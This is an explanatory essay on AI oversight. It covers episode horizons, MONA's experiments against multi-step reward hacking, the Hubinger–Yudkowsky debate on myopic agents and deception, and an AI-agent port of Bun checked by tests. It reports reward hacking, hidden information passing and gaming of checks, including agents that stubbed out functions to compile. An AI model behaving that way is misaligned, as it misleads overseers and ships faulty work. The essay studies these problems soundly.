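R is the reward for the task, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent could get for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals do not need to describe what people value. The idea is that an action with large side effects will usually raise or lower the agent's ability to achieve many different goals.

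Delayed effects are hard to penalize because Q normally discounts the future. With daily steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a loss two years away counts for 0.99^730, or about 0.00065 of its size. If plan A causes a one-off loss of 1 on an auxiliary goal in two years, λ must be above 15 for the penalty to outweigh plan A's lead of 0.01. But with λ that high, a change of the same size tomorrow would lower the agent's score by about 15 points, while the task can add at most 1. The agent would then reject almost any plan that did something useful soon.

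Removing the discount would help, but the designers would still need a model that can predict corrosion two years ahead. They would also have to calculate Q beyond the end of the episode, because an agent that stops at the door can't achieve anything afterwards, so its Q would show no loss. This would undo much of BoMAI's design, which depends for its safety on treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and giving the agent no stake in what happens there. If outside events affected its score, the agent would have a reason to influence them.

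### Two concepts of an episode

BoMAI has a short horizon because its value function sums rewards only until the end of the episode. Developers of neural networks can only choose the rewards used in training, which do not guarantee that the network will learn a goal with the same horizon. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that even the length of the episode can be hard to determine.

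He distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because nothing that happens later affects any update to the model. Within that limit, its length depends on the details of the training method.

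Suppose that each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, a myopic agent should always take the point. Carlsmith reports that Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents on a problem like this in 2020. Agents trained with basic policy gradients, which make actions more likely when they earn more reward within the episode, learned to take the point. But with some settings, agents trained by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, learned to give the points away about 90% of the time, even though the algorithm did not count rewards from future days. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that an agent that usually gives also usually receives 10 points from the day before, and that these points raise its estimate of what giving earns.

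Selection between models can also extend the incentivized episode. For example, developers might train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the final game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even if the developers considered each game a separate episode. Carlsmith thinks this selection may exert much weaker pressure than the training itself. He also notes that language models predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but their training encourages computation that helps with later tokens too, so the incentivized episode is longer than a single token.

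Even if developers identify the incentivized episode correctly, the model may come to care about what happens after it. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible over all time might do equally well, and this goal might be simpler for the network to represent because it has no deadline. Similarly, some people try to influence what happens a trillion years from now, even though evolution never selected humans for effects that distant.

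An agent designed this way could still end up trying to influence what follows its episode for several other reasons. A model that already has a long-range goal has a reason to score well in training, so that further updates do not change the goal. A language model can imitate a character with long-range plans. Raters who reward work for its predicted long-term value may produce a model that pursues that value itself. Even a system that cares only about the current episode could accept a reward now for arranging something that happens later.

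For the town's water supply, this matters most when plan A, which would later cause corrosion, scores 0.94 and plan B scores 0.95. An indifferent system would deliver plan B because it scores higher, but a system that wanted the later harm could deliver plan A and try to hide the corrosion from reviewers.

BoMAI as written avoids these routes because it calculates its policy directly from V. A practical version would need approximations, probably including learned components. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said that researchers would have to check whether each approximation broke the safety result. He thought an approximation would most plausibly do so by allowing "optimization daemons", processes inside a system that pursue goals of their own. He left that research for later, so the proof applies only to the exact version of BoMAI, which nobody can run.

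## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Nobody can run BoMAI, but researchers at Google DeepMind have trained language models on an objective with an even shorter horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which rewards an agent at each step for the step's immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a scoring rule or another AI system. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, provided the overseer can see their value in advance.

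MONA is meant to stop reinforcement learning from finding strategies that people do not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The move was harmless because the rules of Go define winning exactly. But when the reward is only a rough measure of what the designers want, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward. To avoid such exploits, MONA also gives up brilliant strategies that people do not understand.

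MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do what the sensor would have detected. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as a chatbot flattering its user.

### The two objectives

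Suppose that an agent is at step i of an episode that ends at step T. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises:

r(i) + E[ γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) × r(T) ]

Here r(i) is the reward at step i, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. MONA looks for the action that maximises:

rᴵ(i) + rᴬ(i)

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval. Later rewards do not appear, so the agent cannot gain by raising them.

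Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly would raise the agent's score. At step i, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from then until the end of the episode. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now.

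The theorem does not rule out multi-step hacks by a MONA agent. The first part of a hack might happen to win approval, or the model might have picked up a tendency to hack from another part of its training.

### One coding task under both objectives

Developers who cannot check an AI system's work directly may have to rely on checks that the system helped to write. The first MONA experiment imitates this situation with short Python problems. In step one, the model writes ten tests for a program that does not exist yet. Another language model rates the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, and a tenth of this rating counts as reward. In step two, the model writes the program. Its reward is the fraction of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

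Suppose the problem is to sort a list of numbers. The model could write ten varied tests, or it could write the same test ten times, using a list that is already in order. The repeated test is correct, but a program that returns the list unchanged will pass it. That program takes about 34 characters, compared with 42 for one that sorts. If the rater gives the varied tests 1.0 and the repeated test 0.95 (invented ratings, for the arithmetic only), the rewards are:

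| Tests written in step one | Reward in step one | Best reward in step two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.100 | 0.916 | 1.016 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.095 | 0.932 | 1.027 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting favours the easy test because it compares total rewards, whereas MONA favours the varied tests because it compares only the rewards in step one.

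On a harder problem, the model gains more from writing easy tests. If its honest program would fail two of ten varied tests, easy tests raise its step-two reward by 0.2. Even a rating of zero would lower its step-one reward by only 0.1, so this rater could not deter the trick under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA, any lower rating for easy tests is enough to deter it.

But if the rater gives both sets of tests the same score, MONA has no preference between them. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, and asked why the MONA agent does not write easy tests anyway, since they are also correct. Lindner replied that the model would have no particular tendency to write them at first, and that training would not push it towards them. He thought the main reason was probably that the rater, although told to judge correctness, also slightly favours thorough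 tests. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considered the rater a fair stand-in for a person who cannot fully judge the tests but finds ten identical ones odd.

The program in step two can also cheat by listing the expected answer to each test. MONA does not prevent this, because the cheating takes only one step. The length penalty discourages it by subtracting 0.4 from the reward for 200 extra characters.

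### What the experiments found

In the coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards and ten runs of each. They prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it could already solve most of the problems and had little room to improve. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better programs, but the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising words in a sentence, all its tests used a single word or an empty string. After about 500 steps, it was repeating one easy test ten times, and later it settled on programs that returned a constant.

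Ordinary reinforcement learning got a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back, and MONA's programs were better. MONA's lower reward in this task therefore did not mean worse performance. Both versions tried the multi-step trick during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

In another experiment, on simulated loan decisions, ordinary training taught the model to pass forbidden information to its later step in a hidden form. Training with MONA did not, and the model still reached roughly the best score possible without that information.

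The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid with a hole, two boxes and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, which earns 1 point, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. But an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and earn 2 points, minus a small penalty for each move. The researchers also kept a true score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one. On this score, blocking the camera earns 0 and the intended behaviour earns 1, before the penalty for moves.

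The overseer's approval came from a policy that was already optimal on the true score. With this approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time did what the designers intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. In a separate run, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior.

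A fourth environment, in which agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave inconclusive results. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up the third experiment by replacing the ideal approval with learned approval. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

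| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows use data that the DeepMind team released, so they confirm the published result but do not come from a new training run. Heath trained the agent in the third row himself, for 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original, and attributes its poor performance to too little optimization. Its zero for hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has had little chance to discover a trick that uses two.

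MONA could lose more performance in tasks where the best strategy is hard to understand. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval instead reflects how well a given expert would do from each point onwards, MONA does at least as well as that expert. But they accept that MONA would probably miss moves like AlphaGo's, whose value surprised people.

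### The overseer's forecast

MONA can give weight to the distant future without rewarding the agent for how that future turns out. The score depends on what the overseer predicts now, and later events cannot change it.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the two invoice programs, version A's extra speed is worth 0.01. If the overseer notices that version A's dates will overflow in three years and lowers its approval by 0.5, the agent delivers version B. If the overseer does not notice, the agent delivers version A. The agent gives no weight to the dates in either case, so the outcome depends on how well the overseer can judge the program's future effects.

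The overseer cannot solve this problem by waiting to see what happens. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of a model finished the task, and reward hacking returned because the agent learned to steer the frozen model. They recommend basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and they rank several ways to do this. In one of the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish and then scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

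Relying on a more capable forecaster has its own risk. Traders in a prediction market might correctly predict that an action will lead to a high score without mentioning that the agent will get it by cheating. The overseer would then approve the action without knowing why it works.

Even an unbiased overseer will, on average, overrate the design it rates highest, whether or not the agent plans any deception. Suppose that many designs are equally good, and that the overseer's forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. If the agent delivers the highest-rated of ten designs, that design will be overrated by about 1.5 units on average. With a thousand designs, the figure rises to about 3.2.

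Filan raised a related objection with Lindner, taken from a 2020 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who judges a step by imagining its future can imagine it wrongly. If an AI system writes the opening paragraph of a book, the overseer might picture a bestseller and approve, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda for AI. Short-sighted training would then reward the first step of a bad long-term plan. Lindner had argued earlier in the interview that such a plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one. He expects the hacks a system is likely to stumble on to look strange and score lower. That is plausible for ten identical tests, but much less plausible for a date format that looks normal and fails in three years.

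The size of a step matters too. If a model hands over a complete program in one reply, the whole program is a single step, and MONA does not protect against tricks inside it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. If a team had the model submit one function at a time, the overseer would still need to picture the finished program, because the date failure might arise only when one function writes dates in a form that another cannot read. Approving a part before the rest exists is harder than finding defects in finished code.

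The paper advises against using MONA on the systems of its time and recommends better monitoring first. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is some reason to be cautious about that advice, because its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the package run. An overseer judging each step might well have disapproved of opening the registry account, which was useful only for a later step. But these small experiments can't show whether MONA training would have changed what the model did.

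### Can a short-sighted system plan far ahead?

In MONA, the overseer supplies the foresight, but a more ambitious proposal has the AI system do the long-range reasoning itself. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger set out a plan for making AI safe within current machine learning. Its first step is to describe a natural class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never act deceptively. His best guess was a myopic agent, which cares only about its next action.

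In Hubinger's version, the objective concerns the action itself, not its consequences. His main example is an agent that tries to give the answer HCH would give. HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of many copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. If HCH would answer with a fifty-year plan, the agent has to reason about those fifty years, but only to produce the right answer now.

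Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, compared this first step to belling the cat, the impossible part of a plan whose other parts hardly matter. He asked how a myopic system could design a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine, that has to work over hours and days. He argued that finding a design that succeeds is the far-sighted part, whichever components do it.

The commenter TekhneMakre read this as a kind of conservation law. If an AI system's plans would bring about specifically chosen, far-reaching consequences, the system must have reasoned about those consequences. Yudkowsky replied "Endorsed" to a passage that did not include TekhneMakre's other claim, that such reasoning is dangerous by default. Hubinger also agreed with the law, but thought it did not address his proposal, which was for a single optimizer rather than the assembly of short-sighted reasoners that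 TekhneMakre had described.

John Wentworth, commenting as johnswentworth, took Yudkowsky to be saying that important problems require long horizons and that a myopic solver cannot solve them. Hubinger accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that the long-range reasoning had moved into HCH, which was now the part that was dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but agreed that it was probably too weak. He suggested stronger objectives for a myopic agent.

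Another commenter, dxu, giving his understanding of Yudkowsky's view, argued that the new objectives only pushed the problem back a step. An imitator that captures everything useful about a process will also copy its tendency to deceive, he said, and one that misses the deception will probably lose the useful part too. Hubinger replied that an agent imitating something deceptive would obviously deceive, so the solution was to imitate something that does not. Yudkowsky himself, replying to Edouard Harris, objected that imitations would be imperfect and would become lethal when scaled up to do vast amounts of work.

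### Weighing the two arguments

The conservation law seems right if it allows for other sources of foresight. Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, supported it with the example of a trip to a shop when one of two roads may be closed. A plan that always succeeds has to respond differently to each closure, and a complicated plan has many such problems. But an engineer can choose a pipe's thickness from a corrosion table, based on what others learned from older pipes. In a comment under Hubinger's post, Donald Hobson suggested dividing the work on the nanosystem, with software searching all arrangements of 100 atoms for the best small parts and human engineers doing all the long-term planning. MONA fits this broader version of the law because the overseer provides the foresight.

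The law also applies only to consequences that someone chose. The date failure in version A is three years away, and no part of the process reasoned about it. A process with no long-range reasoning can still have far-reaching effects, so reviewers of its output cannot rely on the law for reassurance.

The claim that reasoning about the far future creates a motive to control it needs a separate argument. A student in an engineering exam can work out how a dam will behave over fifty years without having any stake in the dam. This suggests that a system could reason about the far future without wanting to control it, as the first step of Hubinger's plan requires. TekhneMakre replied that this combination is very unnatural, because a system that can plan for distant consequences is already close to one that pursues them. Hubinger agreed that such a system would tend to acquire long-range values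 "by default but not by necessity". When Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't just adopt HCH's long-term goals, Hubinger said that imitation training alone would probably produce the wrong goal. The later steps of his plan are meant to prevent this.

Hubinger also uses "deceive" more narrowly than most people do. He is mainly concerned with a model that behaves well in training to serve some later goal. The student has no reason to sabotage the dam but may still have a good reason to bluff the examiner. Hubinger expected a myopic agent trained on human approval to exploit that approval in unsafe ways, and he considered approval a poor thing to optimize. MONA relies on approval, so even if his argument is correct, the agent could still bluff its overseer.

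Ruling out the other kind of deception would still be valuable. The commenter leogao summarised the idea behind the plan by saying that trainers can learn a lot from watching whether a model seems to be pursuing the wrong thing, if the model is not trying to deceive them. A bad goal is much less likely to go unnoticed by chance than when the model is deliberately hiding it.

Hubinger also offered a theoretical example of a safe imitator, using a decision theory called LCDT in which an agent assumes that its actions cannot affect other agents. Joe Collman agreed that this removes the incentives Hubinger was worried about, but expected the agent to be too broken to do anything useful. For instance, if it simulated HCH, it would reason badly about the people in its simulation.

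The MONA experiments do not settle the dispute, because they use two-step language tasks and a small grid, and none requires a plan with distant consequences. A better test would give short-sightedly trained agents design problems in a simulator where flaws appear only after thousands of steps. The overseer would see each design but not its later performance. If the agents' designs regularly held up better than the overseer's own, the agents would have supplied foresight that the overseer lacked, which would count against the claim that a myopic solver cannot solve such problems.

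Researchers would need a separate test for motive. They could offer the agent a chance to trade a little approval now for influence later. A myopic agent should never accept. If TekhneMakre is right, agents should accept more often as they get better at long-range reasoning. Hubinger would expect suitable training to keep the acceptance rate at zero. Harris had also suggested that experiments could resolve this part of the disagreement.

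Even if an agent always refused, its refusals would be hard to interpret, because an agent with a long-range goal might recognise the test and refuse for that reason. The second step of Hubinger's plan is therefore a tool for looking inside a model to tell whether it belongs to the safe class. He thought this would probably be the hardest step, although the tool would only have to work on models that had not yet become deceptive.

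## A large program translated by AI agents and accepted on its tests

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days, with one engineer, Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, supervising. The translation is a much better trial of accepting a program on its tests than MONA's coding experiment, because the agents had to pass a large existing test suite, while the model in MONA's experiment wrote the tests for its own program.

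According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, people download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and several companies build products on it. He wanted to leave Zig because Bun kept having memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that does this before it can run. Sumner had an interest in the outcome because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model the agents ran on, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

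### How the agents divided the work

The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He wanted a literal translation that looked like the Zig, and planned to improve the Rust later. After a trial on three files, he ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that gave agents tasks from a list.

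In a typical loop, one agent did the task, two others reviewed the result and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but none of the first agent's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the change was wrong. This separation avoids the weakness of Anthropic's transcript monitor, which relied on the model's own reasoning. One reviewer noticed that some code that compiled and looked plausible released memory another library still needed. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

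None of the first draft worked, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became the next list of tasks. When Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders, a shortcut much like reward hacking. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

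The number of test files with failures then fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code.

### What Sumner read and what he left to the tests

On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 individual checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they work with either version of Bun.

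The merge added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 35 days to finish. Sumner read the translation guide, watched the agents' output, checked that the reviewers were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust, and compared a lot of the code side by side himself. For the rest he relied on the tests and the reviewing agents. When he found a fault, he usually changed the workflow that had produced it instead of repairing the code by hand.

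Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted no tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* mentions critics who say that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both claims could be true, since a test can be edited without being deleted. Some edits would be harmless. For example, one test gave Bun a file nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error, because reading it would exhaust the memory set aside for nested calls. The Rust version needs less of this memory and could read the file, so nesting the file more deeply would be a legitimate fix. But changing a test's expected answer to match a new bug would also leave the number of tests the same. Settling the matter would require reading every edit to the tests, which is far less work than reading the port.

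### Defects and performance since the merge

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one) and had fixed them all. Sumner traces most of them to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, which checks that something is true while the program runs. In Zig, Bun's assertions ran in every build, but the agents translated this one into a Rust form that the compiler removes from the build users receive. The assertion also added a file to a list that Bun needs for updating web pages during development, so that feature worked in developers' debug builds but sometimes broke for users.

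Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048 and noted in a comment that the proper value would come in a later phase. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Neither the reviewing agents nor more than a million checks had caught the placeholder.

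The public release, Bun 1.4, followed on 20 August. Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.1, label at least 15 faults as regressions in 1.4.0. One made web requests time out early if their limit was four seconds or less, and another could cut off the end of a download. The 15 can't all be blamed on the port, because Bun 1.4 also contained a lot of new work. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, count more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3. Repairs also brought new faults. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 describe a regression introduced in 1.4.1.

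The performance results are mostly good. In Sumner's benchmarks, the new version was 2 to 5% faster. When one process bundled the same project 2,000 times, the old version's memory use climbed to 6,745 MB, while the new version's levelled off at 609 MB. Bun 1.4 also used a fifth as much processor time when idle, but Sumner and colleagues attribute this to changes in how Bun allocates and reclaims memory, which are separate from the translation.

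Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, supplied the best outside test. It took a script that reproduces a known memory leak and ran it on both versions of Bun. The old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 iterations, while an early Rust build peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 iterations. Prisma also found that its database connections now recovered after a pause that used to leave them stuck.

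Many people were using the port before its public release. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has included it since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The software developer Willison (2026) found a label for Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code when the latest public version was 1.3.14. Two months of uneventful use in a large product is good evidence that the parts of Bun it uses work, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

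### What the tests leave open

Passing a test suite shows that a program gives acceptable answers on the tested inputs, in the respects that the tests check. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a computer testing a billion per second would need 585 years to test them all. Good testers choose inputs that represent many others, so a small sample can catch many mistakes. But the placeholder of 64 would show up only in a test with more than 270,272 long file names.

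In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely gives three conditions for repeating Sumner's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, a willingness to spend a lot on computation, and a test suite so robust that "when the test suite passes, you know it works". Even Bun's suite did not meet the third condition, given the 19 regressions.

Bun's team no longer treats passing a test suite as enough. In October it released a checker for TypeScript programs, ported from Microsoft's version, that passes all 51,210 official checks. Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that for such a complex program "conformance tests aren't enough". The team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and required its checker to report the same errors as the original, on the same lines. This method suits translations because the original program supplies the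 expected answers, so nobody has to write them.

Security is harder to establish by testing, since attackers look for inputs that the testers missed. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review with Claude. It was already fuzzing the functions that Bun offers to programs, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs, and it now began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers too, the parts that read code and data files. In 100 billion runs, the parser fuzzing led to about 15 proposed fixes. A translation that matched the old program perfectly would also keep its weaknesses. Before version 1.4.1, for example, Bun could verify a website's identity against a name that, in some applications, came from user input. The release notes call this an insecure default. A faithful translation would have kept it and passed any test that expected the old behavior.

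Rust offers some protection on untested inputs. Ordinary Rust code cannot use memory after releasing it, whatever the input, provided that the compiler and the code it relies on are correct. But programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot check, and Bun has roughly 27,000 such lines out of 780,000. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, argues that the amount of unsafe code suggests the rewrite did not deliver the promised memory safety. That seems too strong, because many of these lines only call libraries written in C or C++, and an unsafe line need not be faulty. But the protection depends on those lines being correct. It also does not ensure that Bun does its job. For example, the placeholder of 64 broke no memory rule. When it exposed an old off-by-one error, Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of the storage.

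No test in the suite measures whether people can maintain the code. Sumner answers that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand such a literal translation. This should help the existing team, but it also copies the original's design, of which Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had a low opinion. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) calls code quality the main problem between his project and Bun, though he is not a neutral judge, since Bun's developers abandoned his language.

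Piirainen, a Bun user writing just before the August release, counted 15,800 contributions from Bun's bot in a month, compared with 790 from Sumner, and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. These figures suggest that maintaining the code now depends on agents, though they don't prove that nobody understands it. The old version has a similar problem. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes Buz, a project that continues Bun in Zig. Its author opposes the use of AI but plans to clean up the code with AI tools, because he thinks sorting out about 600,000 lines by hand is unrealistic.

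### A compiler with a proof

A machine-checked proof can cover every input. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, is a well-known example. Xavier Leroy, the computer scientist who led the project, described it in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). An error in a compiler can introduce faults into every program it translates, so its reach can be even longer than Bun's. Roughly, Leroy's theorem states:

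If CompCert translates a source program S into machine code C without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behavior, then S allows everything C observably does.

Undefined behavior covers operations that the C standard does not define, such as reading past the end of an array. Observable behavior includes a program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops, but not its speed or memory use. The theorem holds for every source program, including programs not yet written. It proves only that CompCert translates S faithfully, not that S is a good program.

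Leroy's team wrote the proof in Coq, a system that mechanically checks each step. The project came to 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. About 76% of the lines were proof, 14% defined the compiler's algorithms, and 10% defined what programs in the various languages mean. Someone who trusts Coq can know that the theorem is true without reading the proof or the algorithms, but has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses to know what it says. Those come to about 4,200 lines, which is far less to read than the million lines of Bun's port.

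Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues independently tested CompCert and other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that have no undefined behavior. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the final values of the variables. If the values differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

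The researchers also found mistranslations in CompCert, but these came from parts outside the proof, especially the unverified stage that first processed the source code. They found none in the verified middle stages, where the other compilers had many bugs. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study in which they could not find a mistranslation, after about six years of processor time. Random testing could still have missed one, but finding errors only outside the proof is good evidence that the proof prevented them in the parts it covered. Leroy later extended the proof to some of the faulty parts.

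Proving the same sort of theorem about Bun would be much harder, because it would require exact definitions of Zig, Rust, and the large C and C++ libraries that Bun uses.

### Formal and informal results in mathematics

Mathematics is better suited to this treatment because its statements are already fairly exact. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a proof-checking system similar to Coq. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

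If a result has a complete Lean proof, a reader who trusts Lean can skip the argument and concentrate on the formal statement. Otherwise, someone has to check the argument step by step, since a single false step may invalidate it. The model may have taken equal care over both kinds of result, but a reader has much better grounds for building on a formalized one before human experts have reviewed it. An error in an informal manuscript could spread to every later paper that relies on it.

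A reader still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in ordinary language. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than two is a perfect square, which is true only because there are no such primes. A manuscript could present an equally empty theorem as an important discovery, and its proof would still pass the proof checker.

### Whether the specification was the right one

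CompCert had a small error of this kind. Its formal description of one processor omitted the limit on how large a number can fit in a certain instruction, so the proof allowed the compiler to produce an instruction that the real processor could not represent. Rechecking the proof would not have found this, because the error was in the description. It was exposed when Csmith's tests ran the whole chain of real tools and the assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected the instruction.

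Anyone writing a specification for Bun would have to decide which old behavior to keep. Sumner lists 128 bugs in version 1.3.14 that the Rust version fixes, and a proof that the two versions behave identically would have required the agents to reproduce them all. Users may also depend on behavior that the developers consider a mistake.

The earlier invoice program has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a proof shows that version A always sorts invoices by their stored dates. When the date format overflows in three years, the theorem will still be true, but the program will be sorting invoices by the wrong dates.

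## How many defects people find when they review code

Human reviewers, unlike tests and proofs, can object to something that nobody thought to specify. For example, a person reading version A of the invoice program might notice that its dates will overflow. But experiments since the 1990s show that experienced reviewers overlook many defects, and programmers now use AI to produce code faster than their colleagues can read it.

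### Experiments on inspection

Code review began as a formal procedure called inspection, in which several people read the code separately and then met to go through it together. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested how many reviewers an inspection needs. They ran an 18-month randomised experiment on a real project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler for a telephone switching system. The project held 88 inspections, which covered about 300 lines of code each on average. For each inspection, the researchers randomly chose whether one or two teams would inspect the code, whether a team would have one, two or four reviewers, and which reviewers to draw from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

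Lone reviewers found fewer defects than pairs, but teams of four found no more than pairs did. Two separate pairs also did no better than one team of four. Lone reviewers did only seven of the inspections and teams of four did 13, but the researchers' simulations suggested that even five inspections of each kind could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share of defects found.

The result for teams of four is puzzling. In the median inspection, no defect appeared on more than one reviewer's list, so four reviewers should have found many more defects than two. Porter and colleagues suspect the meetings partly explain this. Larger teams rejected more of the issues their members had brought to them, possibly including some real defects.

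Only 13% of the issues the reviewers raised before the meeting were faults that affected how the program worked. About half were false alarms, and the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance. For every thousand lines of code, the median inspection found 12 true defects and took about 22 person-hours.

Porter and colleagues could not calculate what share of the defects their reviewers found, because nobody knew how many the code contained. Later researchers avoided this problem by hiring 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some who seemed to be better reviewers were just more willing to call something a vulnerability.

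### What reviewers miss

Security flaws are easy to overlook because the code works on ordinary inputs. Researchers examined 114 security issues that reviewers had caught and 71 that they had missed in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The reviewers tended to miss problems that took special knowledge to spot, whether of the programming language (such as buffer overflows in C++, where a program writes past the end of its storage) or of the relevant part of the browser. About 1% of the reviewers' comments dealt with security.

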